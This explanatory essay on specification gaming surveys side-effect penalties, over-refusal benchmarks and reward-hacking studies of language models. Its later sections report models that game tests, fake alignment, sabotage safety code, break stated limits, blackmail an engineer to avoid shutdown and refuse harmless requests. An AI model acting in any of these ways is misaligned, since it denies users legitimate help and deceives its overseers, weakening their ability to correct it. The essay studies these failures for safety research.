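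Another remedy is for people to revise the goal at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy much of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also consider an efficient robot, which gives up a missing attribute only to raise one in its goal. People should then reward whichever attributes would currently add the most utility for the resources they use. For the recommender, this means rewarding revenue and engagement at the start and stopping when all four attributes reach 5, where each matters equally. The original goal was therefore good for the first half of the job, but people should not have kept it after that.

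Combining the two remedies works even better in theory. If people always reward the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the robot holds the others constant, the world approaches the best possible state.

These remedies require a lot from people, who need to know how much diversity and well-being matter at every stage. But designers may have left well-being out because it is hard to measure. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and let them change its goal. The programmers in the happiness story revised their AI's goal many times, until they no longer could.

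### Learning the pattern behind the bans

Armstrong's post begins with a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and the list grows to include red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong suggested that the robot treat the bans as examples and learn what they have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases. As in inverse reward design, the robot would use what its designers wrote as evidence of what they want.

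Armstrong hoped that an AI might generalize far beyond the specific prohibitions it was given. An AI told not to vacuum the cat, bleach paintings or obey drunk people might work out that it should not imprison small children. He left open whether any set of examples could achieve this, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

One reader commented that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule can be wrong. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, its experience fits the rule "get the button pressed", which is simpler than a description of what they want. Both points seem right, so Armstrong's proposal should work better for vases than for happiness. Capable models can also generalise too little, as Claude did with its narrow rule in Gallego's grid game. Armstrong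 later wrote in the comments that he no longer really agreed with the post.

Another comment objected that real designers write broader bans. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones, and engineers who patch chatbots know how to write a fairly general rule. This is a good objection to the vase example, which Armstrong's post used only as an illustration. It is weaker against the happiness story, because the programmers in that story do broaden their bans.

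Broad bans can also forbid things that people want. A ban on giving people psychoactive drugs might stop an AI from helping an anaesthetist. The programmers in the story had to word one penalty so that the AI would not close the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. Yudkowsky compares this difficulty to that of defining "poisonous", a word that is simple to use but covers a very complicated set of molecules. Language models can now use such words competently, so designers can state a broad ban without listing molecules. But the exact boundary matters more when an agent searches for high-scoring plans just outside it.

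### Agents that don't search every plan

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone would build the kind of system Yudkowsky described. In a comment on the Arbital page, he wrote that maximising something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason to avoid that design and expected most reasonable people to do the same. Yudkowsky replied that the alternative Christiano favoured would probably also maximise something over a wide range of plans.

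Many learned agents choose actions without comparing every possible plan, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a trained system doesn't fully satisfy even its own training objective. Such an agent might never consider plan B, which makes the problem less certain, but it can still move to a neighbouring behaviour.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports a harmless example. Agents trained to play a cooperative card game habitually responded at once to a partner's hint about colour. When the researchers blocked this, the agents made many of the same plays one turn later. The share of plays that relied on an earlier hint rose from 34% to 66%, while the average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports that, in tests, a language-model agent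 sometimes replaced a banned transaction with others, although the rules forbade that too.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of specification gaming did little harm and that designers could usually patch the objective. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed goal that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Even with the three plans in the first table, choosing at random gives an average true value of about −47, compared with −100 for choosing the plan with the highest score. Success in patching weak agents is therefore poor evidence that patches will work on much stronger ones.

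In the same model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces good outcomes. A related idea is the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of its plans. Suppose the ten highest-scoring plans out of 1,000 are harmful and the rest are fine. An agent that always takes the top plan does harm every time, while a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% does harm one time in ten, which is still too often if the harm is severe.

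Arbital also recommends searching only among approved kinds of plan. If the designers approve only C, they get a true value of 55. But the agent will never use a plan D with a true value of 90 if nobody thought to approve it. Similarly, the cautious robot in inverse reward design would avoid a pot of gold. A penalty for changing the surroundings could leave plans like D available without requiring anyone to list the bad ones.

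## Penalties for side effects in general

An impact penalty replaces the list of bans with a single constraint, which is to change little apart from the task itself. Researchers developed several versions between 2017 and 2022 and tried them in small simulated worlds. The penalties prevented damage, but some also led agents to do odd or harmful things that an agent without a penalty had no reason to do.

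Several of the experiments use the same box game from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a collection of grid games for safety research. Gallego later tested language models in this game. The direct route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, while a short detour pushes it aside. The agent can push but not pull, so it can't get the box back out of the corner. It gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, so the five-step direct route scores slightly higher than the seven-step detour. The hidden score also subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner, but the agent's reward does not include this penalty.

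Two standard learning agents did well on the visible rewards of such games and poorly on the hidden scores, as Leike and colleagues expected. A ban on pushing boxes into corners would fix only this game. Leike and colleagues wanted a general rule that would also prevent side effects nobody had foreseen.

### Counting what is still possible

An obvious rule, penalising the agent when it can no longer return to the starting state, fails even in the box game. After pushing the box aside, the agent can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it cannot restore the exact starting arrangement on either route. The penalty is the same for both, and the agent takes the shorter one. The penalty is also the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

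Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, counted how many states the agent could still reach. If the quickest way from state x to state y takes n steps, the reachability R(x; y) is γⁿ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If there is no way, it is 0. The penalty compares the agent's present state s with a baseline state s′, the state the world would be in under some imagined course of events:

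d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states y, so d is the average loss of reachability. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Pushing the box into the corner makes every arrangement with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it aside rules out far fewer. With this penalty, the agent took the detour.

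Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, counts goals instead of states. The designers give the agent a set of N other goals, which it does not pursue. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Doing nothing is written ∅. In the form used by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent's reward is

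R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent receives the task reward minus λ times the average change in its ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing.

As a worked example of one penalty, suppose a robot has a vase directly in front of it and three other goals. Each goal is worth 1 if completed immediately and loses 10% of its remaining value with each step before completion, so a goal five steps away is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

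| Other goal | Robot waits | Robot walks into the vase | Robot steps aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the vase on a shelf | 0.59 (5 steps) | 0 (never) | 0.53 (6 steps) |
| Reach the door | 0.48 (7 steps) | 0.53 (6 steps) | 0.43 (8 steps) |
| Return to the charger | 0.66 (4 steps) | 0.59 (5 steps) | 0.59 (5 steps) |

With λ = 1, the penalty for walking into the vase is

(0.59 + 0.05 + 0.07) / 3 = 0.24

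and the penalty for stepping aside is (0.06 + 0.05 + 0.07) / 3 = 0.06. The robot therefore pays four times as much for breaking the vase. But it also pays something for an ordinary step, because any movement brings some goals closer and takes it further from others. If the goals lose only 0.4% of their value per step, which worked best in the box game, ordinary moves cost almost nothing.

The other goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough in the box game. Their explanation is that the abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. A trapped box or a broken machine gets in the way of many goals, so a random sample will include some of them.

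The size of λ can determine whether the agent finishes its task. In the 2019 version, the penalty is measured as a fraction of what the agent could achieve towards the other goals by doing nothing. Reaching the goal square ends the game, after which the agent can achieve nothing, so the fraction is 1 and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues used 0.67, which leaves a reward of 0.33. At any value above 1, the reward is negative and the agent never finishes, for the same reason that the delivery robot stayed in its garage.

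The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues penalized gains to discourage robots from avoiding shutdown, even though nobody minds if a robot becomes more able to do what people want. A robot that hides when people are about to switch it off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. The formula counts this as a gain, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

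### Compared with what?

Every impact penalty needs a baseline, and the obvious choice is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent's goal is elsewhere in the room, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But with relative reachability or attainable utility measured from the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. Once the customer eats the sushi, every state that contains it is out of reach, so the meal counted as damage and preventing it reduced the penalty.

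Measuring side effects against a world in which the agent never acted solves this problem, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too, but it creates another. In one game, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns 50 points for saving it. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so a whole vase counts as a side effect for the rest of the game. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each step with a whole vase, and 16 such steps remain. An agent that leaves the vase in safety ends with 50 − 16 = 34 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks three steps later, it ends with 50 − 3 = 47. In the experiments, agents with several versions of this penalty saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which is known as offsetting. Raising the reward would not prevent this, because the agent keeps the reward either way.

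Leike and colleagues had predicted this in 2017, warning that an inaction baseline might lead an agent to "overcompensate" by restoring the default outcome once it had reached its goal. They suggested using a past state instead, such as the starting state. With the starting state as its baseline, an agent later kept the customer from getting the sushi.

Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The agent receives only one penalty for saving the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase whole, so the agent receives no further penalty for keeping it.

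They compared this design with others in five small worlds. In four of them, an agent passed if it did the task without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, putting a rescued vase back, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off switch, so it passed if it left the switch alone and didn't finish the task.

| Agent | Worlds passed | Failures |
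|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | crate, person, off switch |
| Attainable utility, from the starting state | 3 | off switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability, from inaction | 3 | off switch, vase |
| Attainable utility, from inaction | 4 | vase |
| Attainable utility, losses only | 4 | off switch |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, without planning ahead | 4 | off switch |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, with planning ahead | 5 | |

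The agent without a penalty never put the vase back or blocked the pallet, so those two failures are side effects of the constraint. The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers had built the worlds to expose faults they already knew about.

The stepwise baseline has faults too. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step. It would then break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized when it breaks. Designers therefore have the agent simulate the future after each action and after doing nothing, and compare the two. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is not enough. In its example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized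 for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside with the door open, the vase will break if it does nothing, so it gains nothing by going back to close the door. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the agent is even penalized for closing the door, because saving the vase is now a change.

The 2018 paper gives the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes at the next bend, so the default outcome at any moment is a wreck. Measured against that default, spilling coffee on the seats doesn't count as a side effect.

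| Baseline | Unstated assumption | What happens when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world should stay as it was | agent takes the customer's sushi |
| World in which the agent never acted | events would have turned out well without it | agent puts the vase back |
| Doing nothing from now on | nothing bad is already on its way | agent leaves the door open |

### Damage in SafeLife

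These worlds have at most a few dozen squares and one or two things to break. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a larger test based on the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. A pattern that would otherwise stay stable forever can collapse when a single cell next to it changes.

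The agent walks through this grid adding or removing cells. It must build patterns in marked places or remove red ones, then find the exit. Green patterns in its way carry no reward or penalty, and a careless agent destroys them. In some levels, spawners also produce yellow cells at random. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are after the agent's visit with where they would have been without it, averaged over 1,000 further steps. The score is 0 if the agent does no damage and 1 if it destroys every green cell. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, point out that the score can exceed 1 if the agent makes green cells multiply, and that it is unclear whether this is worse than destroying them all.

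Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a crude penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | λ | Task performance | Green damage | Yellow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 0 | 48% | 0.35 | |
| | 1 | 42% | 0.21 | |
| | 1.5 | 26% | 0.13 | |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
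| Find the exit | 0 | 64% | 0.62 | |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 | |

On still levels, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer but somewhat worse at its task. On levels with spawners, a moderate penalty had roughly the same effect as the starting-state baseline in the sushi restaurant. The yellow cells kept changing the board, so the agent tried to destroy them, and its average time on a level grew from 131 steps to 988. When the task was to find the exit, even a tiny penalty ruined the agent's performance without protecting anything.

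The following year, Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. They gave the agent a single other goal, which was to increase the output of a small neural network that had learned to compress views of the game into one number. This goal has no meaning to a person. They compared the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
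|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Remove patterns | about the same | about 75% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

One meaningless goal prevented an impressive amount of damage, and the agent often earned as much as before. The authors suspect that the penalty also happened to guide learning. But the best result came on the task they had used to choose their settings, and they tested the agents on the same levels they had trained them on. Three quarters of the damage also remained on one task and nearly two thirds on another. On those two tasks, the crude penalty protected the green cells better, but the agent earned less reward. Nothing moved there unless the agent caused it, so counting changed cells came close to measuring the damage directly. With spawners, the agent with the crude penalty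 usually earned nothing and wandered about.

The agent's behavior was again sensitive to the strength of the penalty, λ. Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually to 0.1 during training. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Using four or eight other goals instead of one made the results worse, which surprised them because more goals had helped in the small worlds.

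Agents that were better at their task did not reliably cause fewer side effects. In Wainwright and Eckersley's training runs without a penalty, side effects fell by 30–50% early on, as the agents' movements became less clumsy, and then levelled off while the agents continued to improve at the task. Burden and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for 5, 10 and 30 million steps and compared them with one that acted at random, over 13,000 games each. The relation between side effects and other measures of behaviour was sometimes steady and sometimes changed direction, depending largely on how capable the agent was relative to the size and complexity of its environment. A low side-effect score in one environment is therefore weak evidence that the score will be low in a larger one.

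### When doing nothing is no guide

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) collects objections to penalizing side effects in general. The most basic is that inaction is often unsafe. A cleaning robot can stop without doing harm, but an agent driving on a motorway cannot stop steering. Designers could replace inaction as the baseline with a policy that experts consider safe, such as staying in lane and slowing down, but they would have to write one for each kind of task. Experts can also misjudge which policies are safe. Cruise's engineers thought that pulling over was safe, but in 2023 one of the company's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

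A second objection concerns chaotic environments, in which tiny causes have large effects. A robot that crosses a room will, in principle, change the weather some weeks later. If the penalty compares this weather with the exact weather that would otherwise have occurred, every action has an enormous impact, and the agent does best to do nothing. If the designers lower λ until the agent acts, the penalty may become too weak to prevent real damage. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts better, because it can foresee more of these irrelevant differences. Lindner and colleagues repeat a suggestion from a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of single histories. The chance of a storm next month is much the same whether or not the robot crosses the room. This seems right, and SafeLife's scoring averages over many states for a similar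 reason, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that worked this way.

An impact penalty also treats good and bad effects alike. In one example, an agent runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction yields 2 kg of oxygen and another 1 kg of poison, the penalty favours the poison. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, does not help, since a high value makes the agent shut the plant and a low one still favours the poison. The penalty would likewise discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. Designers who use attainable utility can choose other goals that reflect what they care about, such as keeping the river drinkable, but they then have to think of the river themselves, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

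The last major objection is to how people choose λ. Turner and colleagues had suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that a designer who does this may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. The delivery robot switched directly between never driving and driving every day.

They also suggest that the agent treat a large penalty as a signal to ask a person what to do. This would handle the oxygen and poison cases quite well, but it depends on somebody being free to answer, as Waymo's rule for dark traffic signals did.

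### Keeping the world ready for the next task

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because people may want something else done afterwards. If an agent breaks a vase, for example, nobody can later put flowers in it. They therefore reward the agent, when it finishes its task, for how quickly it could carry out a range of possible future tasks. A future task that would take n steps is worth γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

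By itself, this reward brings back interference, because some future tasks involve the sushi. The fix is to also calculate n′, the number of steps the task would take if the agent had done nothing from the start. In a deterministic environment, the agent receives the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. After the point when the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, γⁿ′ is 0 for any task that needs it, so the agent gains nothing by taking the sushi away. In the house with the open door, the vase would have stayed whole if the agent had never left, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

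The table gives the average number of times per game that each agent interfered or caused damage.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

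The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three, but about a third of the damage remained. When nothing in the environment happens by chance, the method also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability measured from inaction, so it does not prevent offsetting. An agent rewarded for saving a vase would again have a reason to put it back in danger.

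According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent loses reward if it undoes the task. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the saved vase may also be large enough to outweigh real damage, and that many tasks have no clear moment of completion. The agent would also keep receiving reward after it had finished, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. They would prefer an agent that undoes what it did on the way to its goal, such as opening the door, but leaves the results of the task alone. This is a good distinction, but the agent needs a model of what causes what to apply it, and Lindner and colleagues leave the problem open for tasks without a single goal state.

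Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, offer a way to set λ. They imagine an agent that acts on its designers' best guess at a goal until the designers tell it the true one. If the chance of learning the true goal is p at each step, the right weight on keeping options open is

λ = p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.5 this is 1, and with p = 0.01 it is about 0.01. The paper states that λ grows without limit as p approaches 0, but by its formula λ shrinks to 0. A limit of 0 makes sense, because an agent that will never receive another goal has no use for spare options.

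It also shows a weakness of all these methods. They assign value to the vase, or anything else, only for what the agent could still do with it. Harm to a stranger may leave the agent's abilities unchanged and so go unpenalized. Turner and colleagues had noted in 2020 that distant effects of an agent's actions might not show up in its estimates of what it can achieve.

### Penalties in 2026

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to any way of scoring actions and adjusts λ while the agent is running. It uses conformal methods, which are statistical methods that turn a record of past errors into a limit on future ones, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is much better than lowering λ by hand and watching the results. But the rate includes only outcomes that somebody or something registers as undesirable,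 so the guarantee would not cover a side effect that everyone has overlooked.

A study from October 2026 returned to penalising particular acts. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), a robot on a 5-by-5 grid is meant to carry four piles of dirt to a bin, one at a time. Its reward depends on a sensor that counts squares without visible dirt, so the robot can also raise its reward by covering a pile with a rug. Trained on the sensor alone, it covered two piles and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt or was still carrying some at the end. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four piles, and its sensor score was the same as before.

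The paper also proves a neat identity for this world:

sensor gain = piles delivered + penalised acts

For the retrained robot, the figures are 3 = 2 + 1. Since it covered nothing, the one penalised act must be a pile it picked up and never delivered, although the paper describes its behaviour as free of such cases. The timing of the penalty may have contributed. The robot earns a point as soon as it picks up dirt but loses the 2 points only at the last step, and it discounts the future by 5% a step. If at least 14 steps remain when it picks up the dirt, the penalty is worth at most 2 × 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.98 points at that moment, so keeping the dirt still leaves a small net gain. Delivering it and fetching more would bring a larger gain, but the robot had to learn that.

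Osei suggests replacing the penalty with a strict cap. If the robot may commit at most K penalised acts, then by the identity it delivers at least its sensor gain minus K. With K = 0, every pile that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin. A robot that never touches dirt also meets this condition, because all three terms of the identity are then zero.

The study used a single layout, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the robot without a penalty. So the penalty alone did not teach the robot to clean. It also covers only two acts, both of which Osei had already identified. A robot that could sweep dirt into a neighbouring room would need a penalty for that too. A person would tell the robot not to hide the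 dirt, and developers of language models can give their models instructions of that kind.

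## Prohibitions in the training and instructions of language models

Developers teach a language model most of its prohibitions through examples, such as a dangerous request followed by a refusal. No set of examples covers everything people will ask, so the model has to extend each prohibition to new cases and may refuse harmless requests as a result. Training on a rule can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

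### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Somebody who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program on their computer. A model that has learned not to help with killing may refuse anyway, a side effect that researchers call over-refusal. They measure it by writing harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and counting how many a model refuses. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such requests. It also contains 200 requests that a model should refuse, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. With its standard instructions, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless requests.

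*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 80,000 harmless requests written by language models. Models that refused a larger share of toxic requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 (1 would mean identical rankings). Much of the apparent safety of the strictest models was therefore a general readiness to refuse. But developers can reduce over-refusal. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor.

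Even a low rate of over-refusal can mean that most refusals are mistakes, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a model refuses 99% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 99 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so about ten refusals in eleven are wrong. That may be acceptable if the dangerous requests concern biological weapons, but it is hard to justify if answering them would do little harm, as with requests for rude poems.

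Developers who penalise only harmful answers implicitly treat refusals as having no downside. But *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, says that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of too much caution are as real to the company as the risks of harm.

Over-refusal was easy to foresee. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests relies on the unstated assumption that they look different from harmless ones, and anyone could have tested this in an afternoon by writing innocent sentences containing "kill" or "bomb". In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began training its models to judge whether their answer would be safe instead of whether the question looked dangerous. A model trained this way can explain in general how fireworks work and leave out the details that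 would help someone build a bomb.

### When training rewards the forbidden act

A prohibition can have much stranger effects if training rewards the model for breaking it. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained an experimental model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks whose automatic tests had loopholes. The model had already been trained on synthetic documents about such loopholes, and it soon learned to exploit the loopholes, a case of specification gaming.

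At about the same time, the model began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning showed it pretending to be better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training with different instructions in the prompt. When they told the model not to exploit the tests, it learned to do so anyway, and its other misbehaviour remained high. When they told it that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it exploited them in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour was 75–90% lower.

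The proposed explanation is that models learn from human writing that cheating goes with other bad behaviour. If a model earns reward by doing something it was told not to do, training strengthens whatever in the model resembles a person who cheats, and such a person might also lie or sabotage. If the prompt allows the same act, the model is acting within its instructions, and nothing connects its conduct with dishonesty. Anthropic calls the use of such a permissive prompt "inoculation" and reported that it had begun using the technique to train Claude.

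The prohibition did this harm only because the tests had loopholes. Without them, the model would have earned nothing by breaking it. Whoever wrote the prohibition in effect assumed that training would reward obeying it. Repairing the tests is therefore the better remedy where possible, and permitting the model to exploit them is for loopholes that nobody has found yet. Permission also has the obvious drawback of producing a model that is very good at exploiting tests.

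Someone who had followed the research could have predicted much of this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), published nine months earlier, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely vanished when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

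It is less clear how often the spread happens in ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks with known loopholes and gave the model documents about those loopholes. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to game its tasks through reinforcement learning alone. The model sometimes found new tricks in new environments but did not become more misaligned in general. The documents may therefore have contributed a good deal to the spread that MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

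Tests may also overstate how well the remedy works. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns in its subtitle that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour "behind contextual triggers". A model trained with a permissive prompt might learn to behave badly only in situations that resemble that prompt, and a test in any other situation would miss it.

### A penalty that backs up the stated limit

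Developers can remove the gain from the forbidden act instead of permitting it. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, November 2026) compared agents trained with and without a penalty for breaking limits that their instructions stated clearly. All the agents started from the same small language model, Qwen3.5-4B.

In one type of task, the agent has to complete a set of computing jobs, which it can do locally or by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions set a limit on these requests, but nothing stops it from sending more. Extra requests get more real work done, and the reward measures work accurately, so the agent can earn a higher reward by breaking the limit. Shen checked that each task had a permitted way to reach its basic goal, and that at least one forbidden way earned a higher reward than any permitted one.

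The penalty is λ for any run in which the agent breaks a limit at any point, and nothing otherwise. If the best forbidden run earns V_s and the best permitted run V_c, an ideal agent keeps to the limit exactly when

λ > V_s − V_c

For example, if the best forbidden run earns 1.0 and the best permitted run 0.7, any penalty above 0.3 makes the permitted run score higher. Shen used a penalty of 1. Unlike the penalty that kept the delivery robot in its garage, this one can be far larger than necessary without making an ideal agent overly cautious, because the agent can always do its job without risking the penalty.

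| | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke it and earned more than any permitted run could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished the task within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under a tight allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a generous allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

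The middle column shows the risk of judging an agent only by its output. Training on work alone made the agent much more productive, even when it had a generous allowance and no reason to break any rule, so a test that measured only work would have recorded a success. The problem also arose in another run, where only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation. After 128 training updates, that agent was gaining from violations in 97.9% of its attempts under a tight allowance.

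The last row tests for the equivalent of over-refusal, which here would mean leaving a generous allowance unused. The agent trained with the penalty went beyond the old limit in 93.8% of the attempts where it was allowed to, compared with 100% for the agent trained on work alone, and did slightly less work. It was therefore a little too careful, but more useful than the model it started from. Each figure in the table comes from 48 attempts, so the zero is uncertain. An agent with a true violation rate of 6% would get through 48 attempts without a violation about one time in twenty.

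Some of this restraint carried over to tasks of a different kind. In one, an agent has a correct product and a valid approval for it, but the owner then changes the checking rules and replaces the approval. The agent trained on work alone published with the old approval, while the agent trained with the penalty renewed its report and got the new approval before publishing. On 32 unseen tasks with similar rule changes, the penalty raised the share of attempts that finished without a violation from 53.1% to 89.1%, and both agents did all the work.

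The carry-over was weaker when the approval itself created new duties. In those cases, the agent with the penalty finished cleanly in only 62.5% of attempts, up from 27.1%. When Shen added the penalty after an agent had already learned to break limits, it removed only part of the habit. Penalising violations from the start therefore seems wise.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and fairly simple tasks, and Shen has not tested whether the effects grow or shrink in larger models. The method also requires a program that can detect violations from the whole history of a run. Such a program can count requests or compare version numbers, but it would have much more trouble detecting unkindness or timid advice.

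### What a rule may teach about character

Anthropic's constitution raises the concern that a rule can have unwanted effects even when a model follows it perfectly. One example is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". The advice is often good, but some people who mention a sad week only want to talk about it. Askell and colleagues write that if training makes Claude recommend a therapist even then, the model may conclude that it is an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs" of the user.

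According to this argument, training on narrow behaviour often changes a model's broader picture of who it is. If a rule does not help the user, self-protection can explain why the model follows it, but concern for the user can't. A model trained on such a rule, however well-intended, may therefore learn to protect itself and do so in other conversations, for instance by giving vague answers to questions about a contract or a rash.

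Askell and colleagues present this as a risk and as their current understanding, and they report no experiment on the therapist rule. In the loophole study, a narrow habit did spread widely, which supports the first step. But cheating against instructions suggests bad character much more strongly than recommending a therapist too often does, so the effect of the therapist rule might be far weaker, or too small to notice.

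The constitution therefore prefers values and judgment to strict rules in most cases, and it explains the rules that remain. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether explanations help. They worked on older Claude models that sometimes did terrible things in fictional workplaces, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives the average rate of such acts for Claude Sonnet 4 in three tests after different kinds of extra training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

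| Training examples | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI faces a similar temptation and does not give in | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also discusses its values | about 30 million | 3% |
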